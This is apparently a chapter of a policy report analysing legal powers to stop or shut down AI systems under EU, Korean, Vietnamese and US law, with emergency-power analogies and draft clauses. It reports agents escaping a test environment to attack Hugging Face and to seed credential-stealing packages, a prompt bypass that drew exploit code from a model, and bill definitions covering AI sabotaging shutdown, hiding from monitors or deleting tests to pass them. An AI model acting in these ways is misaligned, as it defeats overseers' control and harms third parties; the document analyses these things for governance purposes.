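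### Stop duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) contains both duties and powers to stop AI systems, but the duties do not apply yet. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law adopted in July, postponed them because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late.

| Article | Who acts | What the person or body must or may do | Applies from |
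|---|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(e) | Provider | Must build in a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings a high-risk system to a halt in a safe state | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 26(5) | Deployer | Must suspend use if it has reason to consider that the system presents a risk, and notify the provider or distributor and the authority | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 79 to 83 | National market-surveillance authority | May have a system corrected, restricted, withdrawn or recalled | 2 August 2026 |
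| 93 | European Commission | May require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | 2 August 2026 |

The 2027 date covers sensitive uses such as benefits, hiring and credit, and the 2028 date covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use on those dates get more time. A public body that installs a benefits system in 2026 has until 2 August 2030 to comply. A private lender that installs a credit-scoring system in 2026 must comply only if the system's design changes significantly after December 2027, which gives the lender a reason not to change it.

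Even when the duties apply, no authority can order the deployer's staff to press the stop button that the provider built, as Perez points out. An authority has to use its power over products instead. Under article 79, it gives the operator of a risky, non-compliant system at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it, and acts itself if the operator does not. Article 82 covers systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous, and article 83 covers formal defects such as missing documents. A recall can include disabling a system already in use, so an authority can stop one with these powers, though seldom on the same day. Until December 2027, authorities can probably do little about an ordinary benefits system this way, because most of the rules it could break are not yet in force.

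The Commission's power under article 93 applies to the models on which such systems are built, and a provider that defies the Commission risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 2026 amendments also let the Commission's AI Office inspect companies, demand access to certain AI systems and impose daily penalties. But the office must send a company its preliminary findings and respect its rights of defence before formally finding a breach. This procedure is reasonable before a fine, but it is slow if people are being harmed.

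The Act can also assign duties to a company that is poorly placed to carry them out. If a firm puts its own name on another company's high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, that firm becomes the provider. The company that built the system may still be running it, but owes the new provider only cooperation, information and reasonable technical access. Deployers, providers and authorities must notify one another of risks, but none of them has to confirm that the system has stopped. A contract can require whoever runs the system to send that confirmation within an hour.

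### Korea's two acts and Vietnam's law

In South Korea, article 60 of the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization lets the head of any central government agency ask a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies". The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build the shutdown function. And because any agency may make the request and several parties may receive it, each can assume that another will act.

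Korea's newer Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, adds no power to halt a running system in an emergency. If an investigation finds that a company has breached its safety duties, the science minister can order it to end the breach. The act mentions the older shutdown power once, in a provision that funds research into making that power work.

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 2026, comes closer to specifying who must act. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. The responsible state agency can also require a suspension without waiting to see whether the company acts. Systems that were already running have 12 or 18 months to comply, depending on the sector. During that period, the agency can ask for a suspension as soon as it determines that a system risks causing serious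 harm, even if no harm has happened yet. Afterwards, it can require a suspension only after a serious incident, so it may be unable to act until people have been hurt.

### What seven out of forty means

Perez found a binding stop requirement in seven of forty instruments, including these four laws. The other three are two Chinese measures, on generative AI and on humanlike chatbots, and California's AI Transparency Act. The Californian act requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has modified the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated. Only the EU, Vietnamese and older Korean laws provide a way to stop a system in operation. The rest provide for stopping a service, a flow of content or one customer's use.

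Perez surveyed national, regional and international instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI, along with technical standards and company policies. Perez left out laws that regulate an older activity in which people now use AI, and laws that only prohibit a kind of output. The survey is not a random sample, and Perez doubts it is complete.

The choice of instruments makes the headline figure look worse than the state of the law. Thirteen of the forty are companion-chatbot statutes from twelve American states, all addressing much the same problem. Others are voluntary standards and corporate policies, which cannot impose binding legal requirements. If the chatbot statutes are counted as one and only laws that bind companies are included, seven of fourteen have some kind of stop requirement. Only three of them can be used to stop a running system. That finding is more informative, and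 it does not depend on how many instruments are counted.

Perez left out Texas's transport code, which requires the state to suspend, cancel or restrict a self-driving vehicle's authorisation if the vehicle is unsafe. A reviewer who finds no stop power in a country's AI law should also check the law of the sector where the system works.

### When the firm decides whether it has to stop

A duty to stop is weak if the organisation that wants to continue also decides whether the duty has arisen. Under article 26(5) of the EU AI Act, a deployer that has reason to consider that using a system according to its instructions may present a risk must suspend its use. The provider writes those instructions, and the deployer usually cannot inspect the model. A hospital may see that patients are getting worse advice but be unable to tell whether the model is at fault, so it asks the provider, which has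 a commercial interest in keeping the system in use.

The voluntary EU code for general-purpose models leaves even more to the company. Providers who sign it promise to restrict or withdraw a model whose risks are unacceptable, but each provider decides what is acceptable. OpenAI's policy commits it to "halt further development" of a model that reaches a critical level of risk until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026 the company reported that it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached that level in cybersecurity. It paused the internal work that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model to isolated test environments, but continued developing it. OpenAI deserves some credit for acting before it had proof, but the company itself decided whether Astra had reached the critical level and what "halt" meant.

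One reason to leave these judgements to companies is that they know their systems best and can act fastest. An outside authority that had to prove a danger before ordering a stop would often depend on the company's data anyway. Robodebt also shows that public bodies are no better at judging themselves. As with expiry, the better remedy is a trigger that an outsider can check, such as a tribunal ruling, a death or a failed test on a sample that somebody else chose. Korea's test of imminent harm to life at least lets an agency outside the company decide.

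Most of these laws give little weight to what the public knows. A person who suspects a breach of the EU Act can complain to the market-surveillance authority, but the authority only has to take it into account. Complaints from many people about the same error are often the earliest evidence of a fault, so an agency's own procedure should give them more weight.

### Reports to offices that cannot stop anything

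California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents. California developers must report to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. From January 2027, New York developers must report within 72 hours to an office in the state's financial regulator. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers in both states must tell an authority such as the police within 24 hours. A California developer that breaks the rules faces civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

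Neither statute gives the office that receives a report any power to stop the model, or specifies what the office should do next. Other state law might provide that power in a particular emergency, but officials would have to find it during the incident. In the EU, by contrast, developers report to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, the body that can have a model withdrawn.

Many serious incidents would never be reported to the Californian office. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment, and some 700 of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that SB 53 often does not cover events like this. Three of its four categories of reportable incident apply only after physical or other major harm has happened, and the threshold for catastrophic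 harm is 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers models that deceive their developers, but only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, which a developer can rarely judge with confidence. A report may contain little more than a date and a short description, and SB 53 does not let the office demand an investigation.

The EU's reporting duty also has gaps. Its definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property, which appears to mean physical property. The Commission reads the duty as also covering serious cybersecurity breaches, but that reading is not binding. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, but did not report an incident in May in which its agents flooded a registry of software packages with hundreds of uploads, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

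LawAI recommends that California require reports of events anyone can recognise, such as a model getting around its developer's controls, whether or not harm follows. It also recommends letting the state compel records and testimony, and requiring developers to keep the evidence for five years. These changes would give officials better grounds for stopping a system, but someone would still need the authority to order it.

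California may soon have the power to order an AI system shut down. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to require a kill switch, an idea from a bill he had vetoed two years earlier (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The resulting proposals would expand incident reporting and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). As of December, the proposals are not law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January (Newsroom America, 2026, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*). A bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would create a federal shutdown power.

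### A procedure for an agency

An agency does not have to wait for any of these laws. In Nextgov's *The government is buying AI faster than it is assigning authority*, the attorney Arthur Sidney argues that agencies should settle who can halt a system before they deploy it, and keep a record of who later chose to go on relying on it. The housing-benefit office could do this by adding a duty to the powers it has already given several officers:

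> The Head of Appeals must suspend the System within four hours of learning that an event in Schedule 4 has occurred. If the Head of Appeals does not respond within one hour, the duty passes to the Deputy Head, and after another hour to the duty manager.

Other officers may still suspend the system, but the head of appeals now has to. The deputies matter because faults also happen at weekends.

Schedule 4 then lists the events:

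> (a) Caseworkers find at least 10 wrong refusals in a random sample of 200, and at least 10 in a second sample taken immediately afterwards. (b) The Office has not published a month's sample by the tenth day of the next month. (c) A tribunal or court rules that the System's method is unlawful, and the Office does not appeal within 28 days.

Under item (c), Australia's benefits agency would have had to either stop averaging or appeal Carney's first ruling in 2017, and an appeal would have made the dispute public. Item (b) removes the temptation not to measure. The auditor should draw the samples, because an office that picks its own cases can pick easy ones. Requiring a written legal opinion before each renewal of the system's authority is safer than adding legal advice that the method is unlawful, even in draft, to the list, because officials might then avoid asking for advice.

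The numbers in item (a) are a compromise between false alarms and missed faults. Suppose 3 per cent of refusals are wrong when the system works normally. A sample of 200 refusals will then contain six wrong ones on average, but sometimes more by chance. The table gives the results for monthly samples, assuming the caseworkers who recheck the claims are always right.

| Wrong refusals that trigger a suspension | Chance of a needless suspension within a year | Chance of catching a fault in its first month if 6% of refusals are wrong | If 10% are wrong |
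|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 77% | over 99% |
| 12 | 20% | 54% | 98% |
| 15 | 1% | 22% | 91% |
| 10, then 10 again in a second sample | 8% | 59% | 99% |

A threshold of 15 hardly ever stops a sound system, but it misses a doubling of the error rate more than three times out of four. The second sample does better than a single threshold of 12 in every column, but it requires more checking and adds a few days' delay. Rare but severe errors need a different trigger, because a sample of 200 may contain none of them. One confirmed death or eviction caused by a wrong refusal could be enough to stop the system.

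How cautious the trigger should be depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the chance that the system is faulty, H the harm of leaving a faulty system on, and C the cost of suspending a sound one. Suspending is better when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, which means when:

p > C/(C + H)

If a needless suspension costs the office $50,000 in overtime and delay, and another month of a real fault costs claimants $450,000, the office should suspend once the chance of a fault exceeds 10 per cent. If an abrupt stop would do nine times as much harm as a missed fault, as it might on a power grid, the operator should be 90 per cent sure of a fault before stopping the system. The office pays for a needless suspension itself, while claimants bear most of the harm from a missed fault, so the office will tend to set the trigger too high. The board should therefore set the figures in advance and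 publish them. Staff learn to ignore alarms that are too often false, so the board can raise a threshold that has caused several false alarms, but nobody should be able to change one during a suspension.

An officer who stops a sound system needs protection:

> The Office may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise penalise anyone for suspending the System in good faith, even if the System proves to have no fault. That person is not liable for any resulting loss.

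Whistleblower laws in California and Connecticut protect certain safety employees of AI developers who report a serious danger, so they are no substitute for a clause protecting an official who acts on one. The words "in good faith" in that clause exclude an official who suspends an audit system to help a friend. The clause can't prevent quieter penalties, such as a missed promotion, but a duty to suspend helps here too, because the official can point out that the rules required it.

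Finally, a fixed trigger will sometimes be wrong. A suspension on the day before rent is due might hurt more people than the fault, so the officer needs a way to leave the system on:

> An officer who believes that suspension would cause more harm than the fault may leave the System running for up to 72 hours. The officer must first send the Auditor signed reasons, including who is at risk and what the Office is doing to protect them. Only the Board may allow more time.

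During Robodebt, officials could let the system keep running without signing anything. Under this clause, a named officer must sign the decision to continue, and a court, an auditor or a later inquiry can examine it. Officers may start copying the same reasons from one form to the next, so permission to continue should expire after three days and the board should have to vote on any extension. If officers keep writing that they cannot suspend the system because nobody else can process the claims, the auditor should report that the office no longer has a fallback.

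## Emergency powers to order a shutdown

An agency can write rules on when its own AI systems must be shut down, but it needs legal authority to order others to shut down theirs. If no suitable authority exists in an emergency, officials may stretch a law that Congress wrote for another purpose. In June 2026, the US government used an export law to take two of the world's most capable AI models offline.

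### The order against Fable and Mythos

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners, who used it to defend software against attack. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable that bypassed its safeguards. Fable identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one.

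At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign staff, access to either model. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented a customer in a lawsuit over the order. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

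The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable and that the company had refused.

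Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that other public models could find the same minor flaws (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026)). It did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe releases, but wanted a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the one exploit (Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026)).

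These were a company's tests of its own product while the product was off the market. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts backed Anthropic's position, and the government published no evidence against it. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. According to S&P Global (2026), he also said the order had not gone through a review by other departments and did not need one.

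The order's legality depends mainly on what counts as an export. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence and takes effect without public notice or comment. The department has often sent such letters to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies and a regulation on military intelligence users. That regulation applies to particular countries, but the order applied to foreign nationals from every country.

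When someone abroad asks Fable a question, the model stays on its server and only the answer is sent abroad. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department advised that using cloud software remotely is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the controls already covered it.

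The government could respond that a foreign laboratory can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the replies, so access amounts to a transfer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak, because the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States already exclude compiled software, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein raises a more promising argument, that a single answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed for a cyberattack. This supports blocking such answers, but it would justify a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters could not catch them.

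No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside (Stanciuc (2026), *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). It dropped the case after access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). Such a case is harder to win than Hornbeck's over the drilling moratorium, because the export statute exempts these decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its chapter on judicial review. A challenger therefore has to show that the government violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers under the statute, and cannot win just by showing that it explained its decision poorly.

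Anthropic negotiated to get the models back. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos, but left the other restrictions in place "until further notice" (Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and the company restored access the next day. Anthropic had promised to look for security risks and deal with them, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards for future releases. It had also trained a filter that stops the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time but blocks harmless coding requests more often.

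Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick's letter sets no criteria for doing so and offers no notice, hearing or appeal. The episode also gave the department leverage over other developers. When a congressman asked how the government could get the next company to share its models voluntarily before release, Kessler replied that companies now knew the department had "tools at our disposal". *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that some lawmakers in Europe called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and a reason for the EU to depend less on them.

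### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill in the US House of Representatives, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would create a power designed for AI. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced it as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. The Secretary of Homeland Security would exercise this power through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects civilian networks.

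The bill covers a company that operates an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing, offers it to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Few companies are that large, but the Secretary would update the definitions by rule every year, so coverage could widen without a new Act. A developer that only publishes a model for download would probably fall outside the bill, and it could not switch off the downloaded copies even if ordered to.

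Covered companies would have to be able to stop the model producing output, cut off all users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability, or moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. That last measure is a good idea that most stop laws leave out. The timetable is less convincing, because the Secretary must make the rules within 90 days of enactment but has 180 days to publish voluntary standards on how to shut a system down. The bill does not exempt the rules from notice and comment, so even 180 days would be quick for making them.

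The power to issue an order depends on a finding that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
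- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

The fourth kind is very broad because it requires no harm. Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent to get failing software to pass its tests, and the agent deletes the tests. It has arguably pursued a goal nobody intended, so the Secretary could find a covered incident. The order would still have to be proportionate, and a shutdown for this would not be. But Anthropic and its supporters thought the government had overreached in June, and the bill could draw the same criticism with such a loose definition. Congress could address that criticism by requiring serious harm, or a likelihood of it, for a loss of control as well.

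In another respect the trigger is too narrow, because the Secretary can act only after an incident has occurred. A company must have the means to respond to a "credible risk", but the Secretary cannot order it to use them in response to such a risk alone. The bypass that led to the June order probably wouldn't qualify, since it was people who got round Fable's safeguards and nobody was hurt. Even if the bill became law, the government would still need export controls or something like them in a similar case.

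The bill might not cover the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test, even though that attack gave the bill most of its publicity. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the attack involved both OpenAI's GPT and a model the company had not yet released. The test had prompted the models to attempt advanced attacks so that OpenAI could measure how well they hacked.

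OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). But the copy on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, so the sponsors had a draft at least eight days before the disclosure. That may explain why the bill fits the incident badly. It covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and this one began inside a test. The company must also offer the system to others, which OpenAI had not done with the unreleased model. The government could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. A safer bill would end the exception for testing as soon as a system affects anything outside the test.

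Before issuing an order, the Secretary must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The company must carry out the order, preserve the model and its records, tell users where practicable, and confirm to the Secretary that it has complied. The EU's powers include no duty to confirm compliance. If the order arrives at noon on a Monday, the company has until noon on Wednesday to ask the Secretary to reconsider. If it asks at the last minute, the Secretary has until the following Monday to answer, and the request is refused if no answer comes by then. The order stays in force throughout. The company can also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order, if it files within 60 days.

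The bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for ending one, so an order would last until the Secretary withdrew it or the court set it aside. A company that repaired the fault in the third week would have no formal way to prove it, because the period for asking the Secretary to reconsider would have ended after two days. The company could not easily rely on the court instead, since judges normally review whether an order was justified when the official made it, which a later repair does not change.

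A company that disobeys an order faces a penalty of up to $20 million a day. But under a separate clause, a violation caused by a "technical defect" doesn't count as a violation if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. The clause makes sense for a late report, but it might also excuse a company whose off switch failed when an emergency order came, as long as the company fixed the switch within 30 days of discovering the fault. The drafters should exclude emergency orders from the clause.

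In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends in January, when unfinished bills lapse and must be reintroduced. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, had reported little prospect of any AI legislation before the November elections. A separate kill switch bill from Senator John Kennedy also had no timetable for a vote, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. Lieu's bill may have a better chance in the new Congress. He will chair the House Democrats' caucus from 3 January and expects a Democratic majority to hold more votes on AI, according to Saxena (2026), in *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch*.

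### How older emergency powers end

Other fields have had to decide how long an emergency order should last and what should end it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded Boeing's 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the second of two crashes that together killed 346 people. Aviation law lets the head of the FAA issue emergency orders immediately, without notice or the usual procedures. The order applied to American airlines and to anyone else flying the plane in the United States, so it bound the people who could keep the planes on the ground. Planes already in the air could finish their journeys, which is comparable to letting an AI system halt in a safe state.

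The grounding had no end date and lasted 20 months. When the FAA lifted it in November 2020, it listed the work each plane needed before it could carry passengers again, so airlines could tell when they had finished. They had to install flight-control software that compared readings from two sensors instead of relying on one, reroute some wiring, test the sensors and make a test flight. Pilots needed new training, including time in a simulator.

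An open-ended order was tolerable here because the FAA already had detailed safety standards for judging the repair, and most airlines had other planes. AI regulators have fewer standards to apply. Anthropic concedes that the industry has no agreed way even to describe how severe a bypass is. An emergency order against an AI system should therefore specify the tests the system must pass. Otherwise, the company and the government will bargain over them, as they did in June.

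The FAA also acted late. After the first crash, in October 2018, its analysts estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency had the power to ground the planes but judged that it didn't need to. It reminded pilots of the procedure for dealing with the fault and let the planes fly while Boeing worked on a repair. A law that allows a shutdown order only after ten deaths would require regulators to delay in the same way.

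Section 303 of the Clean Air Act has a better trigger and a firm time limit. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) may act on evidence that pollution presents "an imminent and substantial endangerment", so it need not wait for anyone to fall ill. It normally has to sue, but if a lawsuit would be too slow to protect people, it can issue an order that takes effect immediately and lasts up to 60 days. If the EPA sues within that time, the order continues for another 14 days, or longer if the court allows.

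On 14 May 2021 the EPA used this power to order the Limetree Bay refinery in the US Virgin Islands to stop operating, after it had showered oil droplets on nearby homes. On 12 July, a day before the 60 days ran out, the government sued, and the owners agreed to keep the plant closed until they had met a set of conditions. The deadline forced the government to put its case before a judge while the refinery was still shut. Action under the same section can be very slow when the EPA goes to court without an emergency order. In February 2023 the government sued a Louisiana rubber plant over a chemical it considered likely to cause cancer. Two years later it dropped the case before any ruling, and the plant was still running.

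The National Emergencies Act of 1976 also has a time limit, but a much weaker one. An emergency declared under the Act ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it. Presidents have continued Jimmy Carter's November 1979 emergency over Iran every year since. About 50 emergencies were in force at the start of 2026. (The number changes often, and the current figure can be counted from the declarations and notices in the Federal Register.) The Act originally let Congress end an emergency without the president's signature, but after *Chadha* Congress replaced that power with a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

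Both laws make the power temporary, but they differ more in how it is renewed than in how long it lasts. The EPA can keep a refinery shut only by filing a lawsuit, with evidence, before a judge who can refuse, while the president can continue an emergency by signing a notice. A 30-day limit on AI shutdown orders would achieve very little if the official who issued the order could renew it with a form.

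An office's suspension of its own system should still last until somebody lifts it, but an order against somebody else's system should not. The official who issues the order may have seen only a few hours' evidence, and has little reason to review it quickly because the company and its customers are the ones harmed by a mistake. When the order ends, the company can still keep the system off, and must do so if it has a legal duty to.

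Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, proposes a scheme of this kind for AI. An independent agency would spend up to 72 hours checking a specific claim of danger, and could then order temporary measures ranging from a patch and closer monitoring to an emergency shutdown. The order would lapse unless the agency produced a written determination, backed by independent validation, within 30 days. Rasser accepts that 72 hours is very little time to examine a frontier model, but the agency would be checking one claim against tests it had already run before the model's release. This would require far more staff than the government's current testing centre has, which Rasser estimates at roughly 30 people.

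### Orders to keep operating

Emergency law can also forbid a shutdown. Under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the Energy Secretary can order a power plant to run during an electricity shortage or similar emergency. Consumers Energy, a Michigan utility, planned to close its J.H. Campbell coal plant on 31 May 2025. Eight days before then, the Energy Department ordered the plant to stay available for 90 days, and renewed the order in August and November. By the end of September, keeping the plant open had cost the utility about $80 million net.

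The department issued similar orders for plants in Pennsylvania, Washington, Indiana and Colorado the same year. One unit at the Colorado plant had already broken down when the order arrived on 30 December, so the owners had to repair it even though they had been about to retire it. An order that may conflict with environmental law can last at most 90 days, but the department can renew it, so a plant can stay open for years. Opponents have challenged these orders in court, and a reviewer should check for later rulings and renewals.

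The Defense Production Act of 1950 has a wider reach, letting the president make companies accept government orders and fill them before other customers' orders. In April 2020 President Trump invoked it to keep meat plants open during the Covid-19 pandemic. When the families of workers who had died sued Tyson Foods, the company argued that it had acted under federal direction. A federal appeals court rejected this in 2021 because nobody in the government had ordered Tyson to do what the families complained of. The Act protects companies from liability for complying with an order, but informal encouragement may not count as one, so a company that keeps a dangerous system on because officials want it to should ask for the order in writing. Most of the Act's powers are temporary, so the reviewer should also check that Congress has renewed them.

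The government could pressure an AI developer both to supply its models and to withdraw them. The Secretary of War threatened to use this Act to make Anthropic supply Claude, and less than four months later the Commerce Secretary's letter made the company withdraw two models.

An order to keep operating can require an AI system to stay on even if the order doesn't mention AI. Suppose a utility uses an AI system to control a plant, and a state regulator orders it to shut the system down. The next day, the Energy Department orders the plant to keep generating. The utility can obey both orders if it still has operators who can run the plant by hand. If it no longer has them, obeying the federal order in practice means keeping the AI system on, and federal law would normally prevail over the state's.

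A state law or a contract can't solve this, but Congress could add a clause to any federal power to stop AI systems:

> While a stop order is in force, no other federal law or order requires anyone to use the system. A person who must provide a service that depends on the system shall provide it by other means. If that is impossible, the Commissioner shall allow the system to run within stated limits until a replacement is ready.

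The last sentence is for power grids and similar services. It also gives a utility a reason not to prepare a replacement, so the Commissioner should set a date by which one must be ready.

### A checklist for an emergency power

Someone drafting or reviewing an emergency power over AI systems should look for six things.

| Point | What the power should provide | Wording to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Serious harm that has happened or is likely soon, with the evidence in writing | "An incident has occurred", which rules out acting on a threat |
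| Addressee | Whoever can stop the system, including firms that host it or run copies | "The developer", if others run the model too |
| Scope | The mildest measure that removes the danger, and one the recipient can carry out in the time allowed | A ban on one group of users whom the company cannot identify |
| Duration | A short fixed term that only a court can extend | "Until further notice" |
| Review | Reasons at once and a quick hearing, with the order in force meanwhile | A single chance to object, within two days |
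| Resumption | Named tests, someone to judge the results, and a deadline for doing so | "Should circumstances change" |

In a statute, the power might read:

> The Commissioner may order anyone who operates or hosts an AI system to restrict, suspend or shut it down if there is evidence that the system has caused, or is likely soon to cause, death, serious injury or major damage. The order must state the evidence, go no further than the danger requires, and list the tests the system must pass before it resumes. The order takes effect immediately and ends after 30 days. If the Commissioner applies to the court within that time, the order continues for 14 more days, or longer if the court allows. The operator may submit test results at any time. The Commissioner must accept or reject them within five days and give reasons. If the Commissioner does neither, the operator may ask the court to end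 the order.

Under the last paragraph, a failure to respond sends the dispute to a judge but does not restart the system. Some evidence will be too sensitive to put in an order, as the government might have argued about Fable. The statute can let the Commissioner show that evidence only to the court and to lawyers with security clearance, as long as the company learns what it has to fix.

The clause deliberately omits any rule on compensation. If the government had to pay for every mistaken order, officials would hesitate when speed matters. Without compensation, however, a company could lose weeks of income because of a competitor's false report. Congress might compromise by requiring payment only when a court finds that the Commissioner had no reasonable basis for the order.

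Customers need different protection, because an emergency order will usually reach them without warning. Spencer Fane notes that many contracts had no suitable remedy for the June suspension, which was too long for the small credits that providers give for an outage and perhaps too short to let the customer terminate. A deployer such as the housing-benefit office could negotiate the right to stop paying from the first day of a government-ordered suspension, to receive its data and help moving to another approved model within three days, and to leave after 14 days. It should also require the provider to pass on any stop order, or any official threat of one, within an hour of receiving it.

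## Keeping a fallback and rehearsing the shutdown

Even if no statute, contract or court prevents an office from switching off its AI system, the office can't do so safely without a fallback. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that independent fallback systems, retained human expertise and tested transition procedures can make an interruption less harmful.

Many offices have a written fallback plan. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) argues that a fallback which is "documented but not resourced is not a control", and calls a fallback fictional if it relies on a manual process the firm has closed. The law rarely requires more than a written plan. Perez notes that continuity rules for American hospitals, banks and power grids cover emergency operations and recovery, but none requires the ability to deliver the service without AI.

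Dependence probably slowed the Pentagon's removal of Claude, described earlier. PBS reported that the technology was already part of military platforms, and Air Force Times (2026) reported that developers stood to lose the AI agents they had built to search large amounts of data. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to "slow-roll" the phase-out, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the six-month deadline.

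### What staff lose when the system does the work

The best-known field evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor looks for them. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, counting only procedures done without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts that the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of procedures in the three months before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4 per cent in the three months after. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists three objections: the two groups of patients differed in ways that affect detection, the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking, and the number of adenomas found per procedure did not fall significantly.

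A Norwegian trial found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of procedures before that period and 27.2 per cent after it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The evidence about beginners is weaker, because three of the seven beginners did 25 or fewer procedures after the AI period.

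Both studies probably understate the risk for an office that automates its decisions. The doctors still did every examination themselves, but a caseworker gets no practice on the claims that a system decides.

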